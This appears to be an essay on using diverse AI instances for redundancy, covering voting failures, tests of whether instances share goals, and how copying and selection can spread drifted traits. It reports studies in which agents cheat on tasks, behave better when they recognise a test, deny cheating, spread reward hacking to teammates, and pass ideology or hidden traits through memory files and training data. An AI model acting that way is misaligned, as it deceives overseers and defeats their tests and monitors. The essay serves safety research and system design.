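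Suppose three programs control a chemical plant. They must open a valve if the pressure exceeds 100 units and start a cooler if the temperature exceeds 200 degrees, and both quantities are almost exactly at their limits. The first program calculates that both exceed their limits, the second that only the pressure does, and the third that only the temperature does. Each is correct within the accuracy of its arithmetic, but no two give the same pair of instructions. Rounding the values first doesn't solve the problem, because two close values can still round to different numbers. If the programs round to whole numbers, 100.49 becomes 100 and 100.51 becomes 101.

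Voting on each output separately can be dangerous. Bishop uses railway signalling to explain why a voter must choose a consistent set of outputs. In the example, three trains, X, Y and Z, are waiting at a junction with room for two. One program admits X and Y, another admits Y and Z, and the third admits X and Z. All three answers are safe, but each train has two votes out of three, so voting on each train separately admits all three.

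The usual solution is to add cross-check points, where the programs compare intermediate results and agree on a value before any of them acts on it. This requires every team to calculate the same intermediate quantities, which may make the designs more alike. Many control systems don't need these points. In a reactor protection system, either decision is acceptable in a borderline case, and a disagreement causes only a short delay. The Boeing 777 can use the middle value because its commands are numbers.

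AI instances that answer in free text have this problem far more often, because two sound answers rarely match word for word. A designer could use another model to group answers by meaning, but that model becomes part of the voter, and its mistakes can create or destroy a majority. Grouping also brings back the threshold for how close two answers must be to count as the same. Answer A may be close enough to B, and B to C, but A too far from C, so the size of the largest group depends on how the model draws the boundaries.

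Combining free-text plans step by step can fail in the same way as the railway vote. Suppose three instances plan repairs to a network with three routers, at least one of which must stay on. Each plan switches off a different pair, so a majority vote on each step would switch off all three.

It is safer to have every instance choose from a short list, such as approve, refuse or refer to a person, and to keep its written reasons for later inspection. For longer tasks, the instances could vote on specific questions, such as which rule applies, before any of them writes a plan. Like cross-check points, these questions reduce diversity because they make all the instances divide the task in the same way.

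Being outvoted should not by itself count as evidence that an instance is faulty, since both answers may be defensible in a borderline case. If the operator replaced every outvoted instance, the population would gradually lose the designs that judge such cases differently.

### Where to look for shared faults

The specification is worth checking first, because every version depends on it. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor shutdown programs in which only 12 of 104 faults came from the specification, but these made up 10 of the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. Tests written from a specification can easily repeat its mistakes. In another project, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three programs, and every fault found by comparing them came from gaps or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program and two appeared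 in two programs, so the teams did not always misread the requirements in the same way. For AI instances, the specification includes the task instructions, the written policy and any marking scheme used in training.

Clarifying a specification can spread one team's interpretation to the others. Salako and Strigini note that a correction removes one source of common faults but may introduce another if it reflects the view of the team whose question prompted it. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team in one NASA experiment and 11 per team in a later experiment with a better process. In such a process, a coordinator sends each revision to every team and checks that the team has acted on it. Salako and Strigini argue that some communication may make every version more reliable, so complete isolation is not always best. The same trade-off arises when an operator adds an explanatory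 sentence to every instance's prompt because one instance misread the policy.

The voter may be wrong. Powell and colleagues list correlated faults and precision problems in the voter as the main causes of failure in N-version programming. With AI instances, even a short program that extracts the votes can cause a shared failure. If it searches for "approve", it may count "I cannot approve this request" as a yes. A designer should test the program with awkward wording and keep it simple enough to inspect in full.

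Updating all designs at once removes the protection that comes from changing one at a time. On 9 December 2025, five days after the Prysm failure, another scheduled change to Ethereum's rules took effect. Flashbots' *BuilderNet Incident Report* (2025) explains that BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks, began to produce invalid ones because it relied on a component that lacked a necessary code change. The rest of the network rejected these blocks because its software applied the new rules correctly, and BuilderNet got only three blocks accepted in about 55 minutes. An operator can usually update AI models one design at a time, but a new policy or message format may have to reach all of them together, which calls for more testing beforehand.

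Designs can also converge without anyone intending it. Traverse and colleagues found that as the number of electronics suppliers fell, two Airbus teams choosing parts independently became more likely to choose the same ones. The teams now have to coordinate to keep their designs different, by agreeing in advance on different components. Coding methods have also become more similar. Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*, lists automatically generated code for the A330 and A340's primary computers and handwritten code for their secondary ones. On the A380, both types of computer combine automatically generated command programs with handwritten monitoring programs, although Traverse and colleagues say the code-generating tools differ.

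On Ethereum, the choices of individual operators can have the same effect. Prysm's developers reported that, as a result of the December failure, Lighthouse may have been running more than 56% of the network by 12 December. Each operator had good reason to leave a client that had just failed, but their moves left the network more exposed to a fault in Lighthouse. Designs from different AI suppliers could also converge, for example through distillation, so an operator should recount joint failures even when nobody has deliberately changed a design.

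Flight computers and Ethereum clients have no goals of their own, so these cases can't show whether different designs would pursue the same goal. The engineers only had to check whether each version met its specification, but an AI instance could pass every test and still pursue some other goal.

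## Testing whether varied instances share a goal

The changes that make instances make different errors can also give them different goals. Training does not fully determine a system's goal, because developers reward answers, and many goals can lead to the same answers on the training cases. Suppose every request that broke the policy in training also came from an unfamiliar account. One instance might learn to uphold the policy, a second to refuse strangers, and a third to give whatever answer the grader seems likely to accept. All three would score equally well, and the difference would appear only later, for example when a familiar account asks for something the policy forbids.

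Designers vary the training data, architecture or random seed across instances because training can produce several different solutions, and they hope these solutions will have different faults. The same variation may also give the instances different goals.

Goals also depend on concepts. An instance told to protect the public needs some idea of who the public is and what would harm it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a system's goal may change if the concepts that define it shift in meaning as the system learns. Instances trained on different text could have a similar problem from the start, because they might use the same words to mean slightly different things.

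### Whether a designer can hold the goal fixed

A designer could keep the goal the same and vary everything else if each system stored its goal as a distinct part that the designer could copy into another design. The copied part would also have to mean the same thing in the new design, and the rest of that system would have to act on it.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that language models represent what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and calculated a utility, or degree of preference, for each outcome. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict these utilities from a model's internal activity. The probes succeeded and were more accurate in larger models. But a designer who can read a preference from a model's activity cannot necessarily remove it or move it to another model, because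 the preference may depend on everything else the model has learned.

Giving different base models the same training in values does not seem to be enough to give them the same values. Developers often train a reward model to score answers, then use its scores to train a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments with reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using identical data and settings. The reward models kept different value biases, which the researchers traced to the base models. Reward models only score text, so this is not direct evidence about what a system that takes actions would pursue.

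### Copies with a shared purpose

Carl Shulman's earlier paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers how strongly copied emulations could share a purpose. An emulation is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The superorganism's operator exhaustively tests an emulation's loyalty, saves it, and starts as many copies as the work requires. Each copy agrees to be deleted after a short time, before experience can change its values, and a fresh copy of the saved state replaces it.

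This is a uniform population with very frequent resets. If an operator instead starts instances from several master versions, a reset returns each instance to its own version's goal, so any difference between the versions remains.

Even exact copies can have conflicting goals if each copy's goal refers to itself. Finnveden and his co-authors note that copies of a human brain could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Two AI instances would have the same problem if each aimed to keep itself running. Shulman's superorganism avoids this problem because its members care more about their shared aims than about their own survival. He thinks many combinations of values and beliefs could give members this priority, so they need not agree on everything else.

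The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He took Shulman to be assuming that a mind's values fit in a small file that is very easy to copy into every part of a large system. Hanson doubted that values separate so easily from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Using only short-lived copies of one mind would avoid this but would reduce innovation. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each task than a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge what the specialists have learned.

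Hanson also questioned how much shared values matter. Agents with identical values can still coordinate badly, while property rights, contracts and trade let people with different values work together. He accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree on values, but saw no reason to expect much more large-scale coordination as a result.

Hanson's objections apply less to a redundant population than to a superorganism that runs a civilisation. Seven instances that judge the same requests do not need to specialise, so the loss of innovation is small. Contracts can settle who gets what, but they cannot make a vote more likely to produce the right answer. His doubt about separating values from the rest of a mind still applies fully, because design diversity changes the rest of the mind.

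Shulman also found a use for groups known to have different goals. Suppose two states that distrust each other sign a treaty limiting dangerous technology, and each state's government consists of copies of a different emulation. They could enforce the treaty through joint inspection teams with members from both lineages. Each member would have its own way to raise the alarm, and regular resets would stop the inspectors from carrying secrets home. Such a team does not need a common goal, because it does not vote and one honest alarm is enough.

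### A central interpreter

*AGI and Lock-in* warns that separately held values can lead to conflict as part of an argument about supervision. It compares two ways for an institution to check its AI systems. In one, each checker has its own understanding of the institution's goal and judges whether other systems have strayed too far from it. In the other, a central source interprets the goal, and checkers ask only whether each system intends to do what that source wants.

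For a complex goal, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman tentatively prefer the central source. The institution can then put substantial resources into getting one interpretation right. Checking is also easier because it splits into two simpler questions: whether a system's beliefs about what the interpreter would say match the interpreter's actual answers, and whether the system is motivated to act on those beliefs. A system that meets an unfamiliar case will ask for clarification, whereas one with only roughly the right values might go ahead on its own. When nobody can tell how the goal applies, the interpreter can make a ruling that everyone follows, which avoids conflict between parts of the institution.

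A designer could combine this arrangement with diverse instances. For example, the interpreter might rule that the policy forbids any request that would let outside software alter a safety control, and the diverse instances would then vote on whether a particular request would do that. The ruling turns a question of value into a question of fact, which diverse designs can help answer. But an instance with a different goal could misreport the facts, so the designer would still have to test its motivation.

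The three authors admit that centralisation creates a single point of failure. If the interpreter misunderstands the goal, every system that follows it acts on the misunderstanding. They suggest using several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone else uses the result. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because interpreters copied from one master version may share a misreading, and interpreters with different designs may have different goals. However, a designer can examine a few interpreters much more thoroughly than a whole population. Distance also limits the scheme, since parts of an institution spread across interstellar distances could not consult a common source in time.

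### What a vote means when goals differ

Voting corrects errors when the voters seek the same answer and each is more likely than not to find it. When the instances have different goals, there may be no answer that is best for all of them. The vote then measures how many instances prefer each answer, and adding instances only makes that measurement more precise.

Suppose three instances must decide whether to repair a network by replacing the faulty equipment, patching it or building a bypass. They agree on every fact about safety, cost and length of outage, but the first cares most about safety, the second about cost and the third about keeping the outage short.

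| Instance | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safety) | Replace | Patch | Bypass |
| 2 (cost) | Patch | Bypass | Replace |
| 3 (short outage) | Bypass | Replace | Patch |

Instances 1 and 3 prefer replacing to patching, instances 1 and 2 prefer patching to bypassing, and instances 2 and 3 prefer bypassing to replacing. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each instance's own ranking is consistent. Social choice theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

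If the operator decides by successive votes, the result depends on the order of voting. If the first vote is between replacing and patching, replacing wins and then loses to the bypass. If it is between patching and the bypass, patching wins and then loses to replacing. If it is between replacing and the bypass, the bypass wins and then loses to patching. Adding ten more instances of each kind would leave each majority at two thirds.

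Such cycles are uncommon. Three instances that rank three plans at random would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6%, and cycles cannot occur in a vote between only two options. A more ordinary danger is that a few instances with another goal use up the population's margin for error. The seven instances that each wrongly approve an invalid request one time in ten, independently of one another, together approve about 0.27% of invalid requests. Now suppose two of them aim to weaken the policy and always approve. The other five can still outvote them, but an invalid request passes if at least two of the five make a mistake. This happens 8.1% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 10% error rate of a single honest instance.

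### How much current models differ

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of how models settle conflicts between values. The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had three models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user wants a board-meeting paragraph that promises a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one side.

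Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered about 300,000 requests. For each request, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used that scale to score every answer. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

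Some of the differences were between developers. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. But business effectiveness did not clearly vary by developer, even though some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others. OpenAI's five models also disagreed with each other, although all were trained to follow the same published specification. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues still had 26,295 requests on which these models strongly disagreed.

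The researchers wrote the requests to force a conflict, so these figures do not show how often models would disagree in ordinary work. Some of the disagreement also came from the specification rather than from different goals. Graders found that all five of OpenAI's models breached the specification, or could not confirm that they complied, in 0.7% of cases where the models disagreed little and 9.7% of cases where they disagreed strongly. Many of the latter cases involved principles that contradicted each other or allowed several readings. The three models that graded compliance had the same difficulty, and each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of verdicts.

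Tests of cheating measure what models do rather than what they favour in an answer. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of safety tests. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat on an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

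The range within one developer can be almost as wide. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so choosing every instance from one company does not guarantee similar conduct. The rates are uncertain (Claude Opus 5.5's was 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%), but a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. It is harder to tell whether the gap reflects different goals. A model might cheat less because it cares about the task, because it notices fewer loopholes, or because its developer trained it on similar scenarios.

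### Differences between training runs

A designer also needs to know how much goals differ when only the random seed changes, since any separately trained population will have at least that much variation. Nobody has measured this well for large models, but some related measurements exist.

*PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of small language models, ten for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Apart from a few outliers, the runs developed very consistently. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models gave to the next token in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models became more similar early in training and then less similar. The larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smaller ones did not.

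Both results are about predicting text, and two models can predict text equally well while having different goals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a test closer to conduct, in which researchers fine-tuned models several times on the same data with the same settings and measured how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though random sampling of its answers may have added to the gap. Chance in training therefore seems to matter less than the choice of model. Outliers like this one are still a reason to test every trained instance, since a good result for one run may not hold for the next.

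### Whether values converge as models grow

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models tend to have more similar utilities, even across model families, which would make diverse populations safer. They compared the preferences of 23 models over 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models also clustered closely on a separate set of 150 proposals for American policy. The researchers suggest that training on overlapping data is the cause.

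This is compatible with the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found. Mazeika and colleagues measured similarity over a broad range of outcomes, where most comparisons are easy. Suppose one instance values four outcomes at 10, 9, −8 and −9, and another values them at 9, 10, −8 and −9. Their cosine similarity is 0.997, where 1 means that the two patterns match exactly, but they vote differently between the first two outcomes. Zhang and colleagues looked for such close choices. The models they tested were among the most capable of their time, so convergence had not removed the differences.

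Convergence is also less helpful if it leads to values that nobody chose. The preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Instances that all had these preferences would pass any test for a common goal. If overlapping training data causes the convergence, a designer who trains instances on separate text to reduce shared errors may also make their values less alike.

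### A test for a common goal

A designer can test for goal divergence by giving all the instances the same dilemmas and removing other causes of disagreement one at a time.

The dilemmas should come from the population's own work and set two legitimate aims against each other, such as public safety and the cost of a repair. Each dilemma needs a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues' method of pairing values and then wording the request to favour one of them can easily produce many dilemmas. Some should concern the instances themselves. If an operator asks two instances which of them to reset and each answers "the other one", their answers are identical but their aims conflict. The designer should therefore record which outcome each instance chose as well as what it wrote.

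Every dilemma should state the relevant facts, including the likely result of each option. Before asking for a decision, the designer asks each instance what it expects to happen under each option. If their predictions differ, the designer adds the missing information or drops the dilemma. Otherwise a disagreement about whether a patch will hold could be mistaken for a disagreement about how much safety matters.

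Each instance then answers every dilemma many times, in a fresh state and without seeing the others' answers, while the designer varies the order of the options. Repetition shows how much disagreement is noise. Suppose one instance approves an action with probability p and another with probability q. Two separate runs of the first instance disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). A run of one disagrees with a run of the other with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average disagreement within the instances from the disagreement between them leaves

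(p − q)².

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the instances disagree in 26% of paired runs, but 25 of those 26 percentage points are noise. If q is 0.2 instead, they disagree in 74% of paired runs, and 49 points remain after subtracting the noise. With 20 runs, an estimate of p can be wrong by about 20 percentage points, and with 100 runs by about 10. Among hundreds of dilemmas, some large gaps will appear by chance, so the designer should rerun the dilemmas that show them.

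The designer can then look for the cause of each disagreement that remains.

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Different beliefs about the facts | State the disputed fact in the dilemma and ask again |
| Different readings of the instructions | Rewrite the ambiguous sentence and ask again |
| A filter outside the model | Look for blocked answers, or repeat the test without the filter |
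| Chance in training | Compare instances trained in the same way with different seeds |
| Different goals caused by the design | See whether the disagreement survives the other checks |

Filters are easy to overlook. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate safety classifier that Anthropic had added to Opus. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) shows how to test for the effects of chance in training, although it concerns cognitive biases rather than goals. Its researchers fine-tuned each model with three seeds, kept everything else constant, and measured how much the biases varied. If two designs differ no more than two seeds of one design do, the designer has no reason to attribute the difference to the data or the architecture, though the instances may still have different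 goals.

A remaining disagreement matters only if it could change a vote. If it could, the designer may remove the instance, retrain and retest it, or let it vote only on questions of fact.

### What the test would miss

A capable instance may recognise the test and behave differently in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to cheat. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so the size of the effect is tentative. But if one instance in a population recognises tests and another does not, the first may appear to share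 a goal that it abandons in real work.

The results also depend on which temptations a test includes. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on the benchmark that peralice used. Instances can agree on every dilemma in a test and still differ on kinds of dilemma that the test omits.

Asking the instances about their goals does not solve this. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model may deny preferring one country's people even though its choices imply that it does. Choices are better evidence than statements, but still imperfect. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they picked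 the outcome they had given the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

A designer can watch the instances at work instead. The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions and flag cheating. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A monitor related to one of the instances may also miss more of that instance's faults.

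*AGI and Lock-in* proposes stronger methods for the future. Testers at least as capable as the system they test could spot the clues that reveal a test, and build tests that leave the system unsure whether it is being tested. Tools for reading a system's internal computations might show whether it is trying to work out if it is in a test, or let testers make it believe it is not. Nobody can yet do this reliably enough to certify that two different designs share a goal.

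Testing instances one at a time also misses what they do together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheat alone may cheat after seeing a teammate do it. An instance that keeps what it learns can also drift after the test, so the designer has to test it again or reset it to the state that passed.

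## Preventing differences between instances from being copied and selected

An instance whose goal has drifted since its last test has only one vote. If the operator copies it, each copy also votes, and repeated copying can turn one drifted instance into a majority. Copying also multiplies useful differences, so an operator who wants better results always has a reason to copy some instances more than others.

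### When a difference can spread

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich apply to AI the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must vary, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must tend to inherit them. For AI instances, reproduction means copying. Most computer viruses only partly meet these conditions. Some spread faster than others, but they have no source of new variation, so Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case of evolution.

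George Price published an equation in the same year that separates selection from other causes of change. Let z be 1 for an instance that has some trait and 0 for one that lacks it. Let w be the number of instances in the next round that descend from it, counting the instance itself if it keeps running, and let w̄ be the average of w. The Price equation is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Δz̄ is the change in the trait's share of the population from one round to the next. Cov(w, z) is the selection term, which is positive when instances with the trait leave more copies than the others. E(w Δz) is the transmission term, where Δz is the difference between an instance and the average of its copies, and instances with more copies count for more. This term is zero if every copy matches its original.

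Suppose 5% of instances have a trait that gives them 10% more copies, so that w is 1.1 for them and 1 for the rest. The average w̄ is 1.005. For a trait that is either present or absent, the selection term is the share with the trait, times the share without it, times the difference in w:

0.05 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.00475.

Dividing by 1.005 gives a rise of about 0.0047, so the trait's share goes from 5% to 5.47%. This rise is small, but each round multiplies the ratio of instances with the trait to instances without it by 1.1. The ratio starts at 1 to 19 and passes 1 to 1 after ln 19 / ln 1.1 ≈ 30.9 rounds, so the trait has a majority in the 31st round. After another 31 rounds, 95% of the population has it.

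A designer can make the selection term zero either by making all instances alike, so that z does not vary, or by having every instance leave the same number of copies whatever its traits, so that w does not vary.

Preventing inheritance changes the transmission term. Suppose the 5% acquired their trait through experience, and the operator starts every copy from a master version that lacks it. Each copy of an instance with the trait then differs from its original by −1, and the transmission term is 0.05 × 1.1 × (−1) = −0.055. Adding the selection term gives −0.05025, and dividing by 1.005 gives a change of −0.05, so the trait disappears in one round despite its copying advantage. Diversity therefore exposes a population to selection only if copies inherit the differences and the differences affect how many copies are made of each instance.

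A trait can spread even if it is not the reason an instance was copied. Copying an instance copies all of its traits, so an operator who runs more instances of the fastest design also spreads that design's goal.

Chance can also spread a difference through a small population. If the operator fills each vacancy with a copy of a randomly chosen instance, the selection term averages zero but is rarely zero in any one round. In a population of seven, a trait that starts in one instance and gives no advantage has a one in seven chance of eventually reaching all of them. Replacing the random choice with exact quotas avoids this risk.

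### Copying errors and learned differences

In living things, much variation begins as copying errors. Boudry and Friederich put the raw error rate of DNA copying at one in 100,000 letters, and cite a rate of at most one in ten billion for cells like ours after proofreading and repair. Even the lower rate would be high for an AI system. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would pick up about 1,600 wrong bits every time someone copied it.

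*AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction can virtually eliminate copying errors. An operator can also calculate a fingerprint for each copy, a 256-bit number that depends on every bit of the file, and discard any copy whose fingerprint differs from the master version's. The chance that a randomly damaged copy would match is about one in 10⁷⁷. With these safeguards, copying adds practically no variation to the population.

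The remaining sources of variation are design diversity and the value drift that the paper concedes. Unlike mutation, both are largely under the operator's control, because the operator decides which designs to run and whether an instance's successors inherit anything it has learned.

### Four safeguards and their gaps

The Price equation suggests four safeguards, each of which leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | How it limits selection | What it leaves open |
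|---|---|---|
| Only a few master versions | The operator can thoroughly test every difference that copies could inherit | The versions may have different goals |
| Fixed quotas | Each version keeps the same number of instances whatever its results | Instances can influence one another |
| Frequent resets | Instances lose what they have acquired | Faults in the master version return |
| No copying of altered instances | New instances cannot inherit learned differences | Learned differences may enter training data |

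An operator might run seven instances: three from version A, two from B and two from C. If an instance of B crashes or misbehaves, the operator replaces it with another from B. The instances should have no access to the program that starts them, because an instance that could start others could increase the number of its own copies.

Vaid's experiments suggest that a reset removes most of the effect of seeing another agent cheat, at least for the one model tested. Agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen the cheat. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, and it cheated 39% of the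 time if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not.

A reset has to cover everything the next instance will read. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, wiped agents' conversations between sessions but left their files in place. They then used mutation and selection to find messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. Some of these messages carried an ideology through ten successive agents because each agent wrote it into its memory or configuration files. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune.

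The last two safeguards also discard useful experience. To keep some of it, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the institution experiment to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a needed skill, then test the result. The changed system becomes a new master version. This takes longer than copying an experienced instance, but the operator knows what changed and why.

### Bodies and beehives

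Animal bodies use something like the first of these safeguards. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and a mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours can spread at the body's expense, as in cancer. Each body starts from a single fertilised egg, which biologists call a single-cell bottleneck. This limits conflict among the cells by removing inherited differences between them at the start of each generation.

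Suppose 10% of the cells that could found new bodies carry a mutation of this kind. If each body starts from ten cells, 65% of bodies will contain at least one mutant cell, almost always alongside normal cells that it can outgrow. If each body starts from one cell, 10% of bodies will be entirely mutant and the rest will have no mutant cells. Because no body starts out mixed, selection can't favor mutant cells over normal ones within a body, and the mutant bodies must compete as wholes with healthy ones.

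As with the cells of a body, when all instances come from one master version, they all share any inherited fault, so a tester can look for it in a single copy. New differences still appear later, through mutation in cells and learning in instances. A body carries its mutations until it dies, but an operator can remove what an instance has learned at any time by resetting it.

Honeybee colonies are more genetically varied because a queen usually mates with many males, which makes her worker daughters less closely related. If k males father equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness between two workers is 0.25 + 0.5/k, or 0.75 with one father and 0.30 with ten.

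The variety protects the colony against disease. Seeley and Tarpy (2007), in *Queen promiscuity lowers disease within honeybee colonies*, infected colonies with the bacterium that causes American foulbrood, which kills larvae. Colonies whose queens carried sperm from several males had less severe disease and were stronger at the end of summer than those whose queens carried sperm from one.

Ratnieks (1988), in *Reproductive Harmony via Mutual Policing by Workers in Eusocial Hymenoptera*, showed why lower relatedness can lead workers to suppress one another's reproduction, although it might be expected to cause more conflict. Workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25. Her relatedness to another worker's son averages 0.125 + 0.25/k, where k is the number of males that fathered the workers. This is 0.375 with one father, 0.25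 with two and 0.15 with ten. With more than two fathers, a worker therefore passes on more of her genes if she destroys other workers' eggs and helps to raise the queen's sons. Honeybee workers destroy most eggs laid by other workers.

A colony can have diverse workers without much competition among them to reproduce, because nearly all reproduction goes through the queen. Master versions can play the same role in a diverse AI population. Worker bees police one another because natural selection favoured it. AI instances have no comparable reason to do so, and the operator therefore has to enforce the rule that new instances are copied only from master versions.

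### How selection returns

An operator can adopt all four safeguards and still reintroduce selection through ordinary management, most directly by running more instances of the version with the best results. This spreads real skill if the results are accurate, but it can also spread traits that only make results look good.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained coding models in a way that led them to cheat by tampering with the software that tested their programs. An orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks, then chose one of four coders for each task after seeing their earlier programs and pass records. Several orchestrators chose the one cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model in its place, although they were instructed to get tasks solved correctly at low cost. The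 orchestrators only assigned tasks and did not copy models, but an operator who started more instances of the busiest coder would be selecting for cheating.

Better tests reduce this risk. Hu and colleagues' stricter test ran each program in isolation and compared its answers directly with the correct ones, which blocked the three known tricks. The orchestrators had received results only from the weaker test.

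Replacing outvoted instances is another form of selection. Suppose four instances come from version A and three from version B, and the versions disagree about one case. If the operator replaces the three outvoted instances with copies of A, a single disagreement makes the population uniform, even if B was right. Restarting each instance from a master copy of its own version avoids this.

Choosing upgrades can be the strongest selection of all, because one winner supplies every copy. Suppose an operator trains 20 candidates for a new master version, each with a 5% chance of learning to cheat on the performance test, and any cheat outscores every honest candidate. The chance that the operator picks a cheat is

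1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A trait with a 10% copying advantage took 31 rounds to reach a majority, but here it can take over in one round. Training only five candidates lowers the risk to 23%. If the operator keeps all 20 but first screens them with a separate test that catches nine in ten cheats, the risk falls to about 10%.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes AI systems that would test altered copies of themselves and new systems that might replace them. Loyalty has to be a requirement for admission in these tests, because if it is only one part of an overall score, a candidate can make up for a poor loyalty result with better performance elsewhere.

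### Hidden traits in training data

Fixed quotas do not stop instances from picking up traits from one another, which enters the Price equation through the transmission term. In the first example, if 1% of the instances without the trait acquired it each round, the transmission term would start at 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, twice the selection term.

Uniformity can make this kind of spread easier. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it continue short sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers, then train a student model on the rest. If the student started from the same base model as the teacher, it often names the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and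 colleagues concluded that the effect requires a shared base model.

An operator who trains the next master version on the current instances' work could therefore pass on a trait nobody can see in the data. The trait can also be more consequential than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy and then answered unrelated instructions. Training on those answers improved the letter counting of a student with the same base model by 16.8 percentage points, or 32.5 points in a second version of the experiment. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, and a control student scored 9.3%.

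Other tests between different models mostly gave similar results, although a shared base no longer looks strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between the OLMo and Qwen models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more combinations on small models and found weak transfer. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in those cases.

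| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

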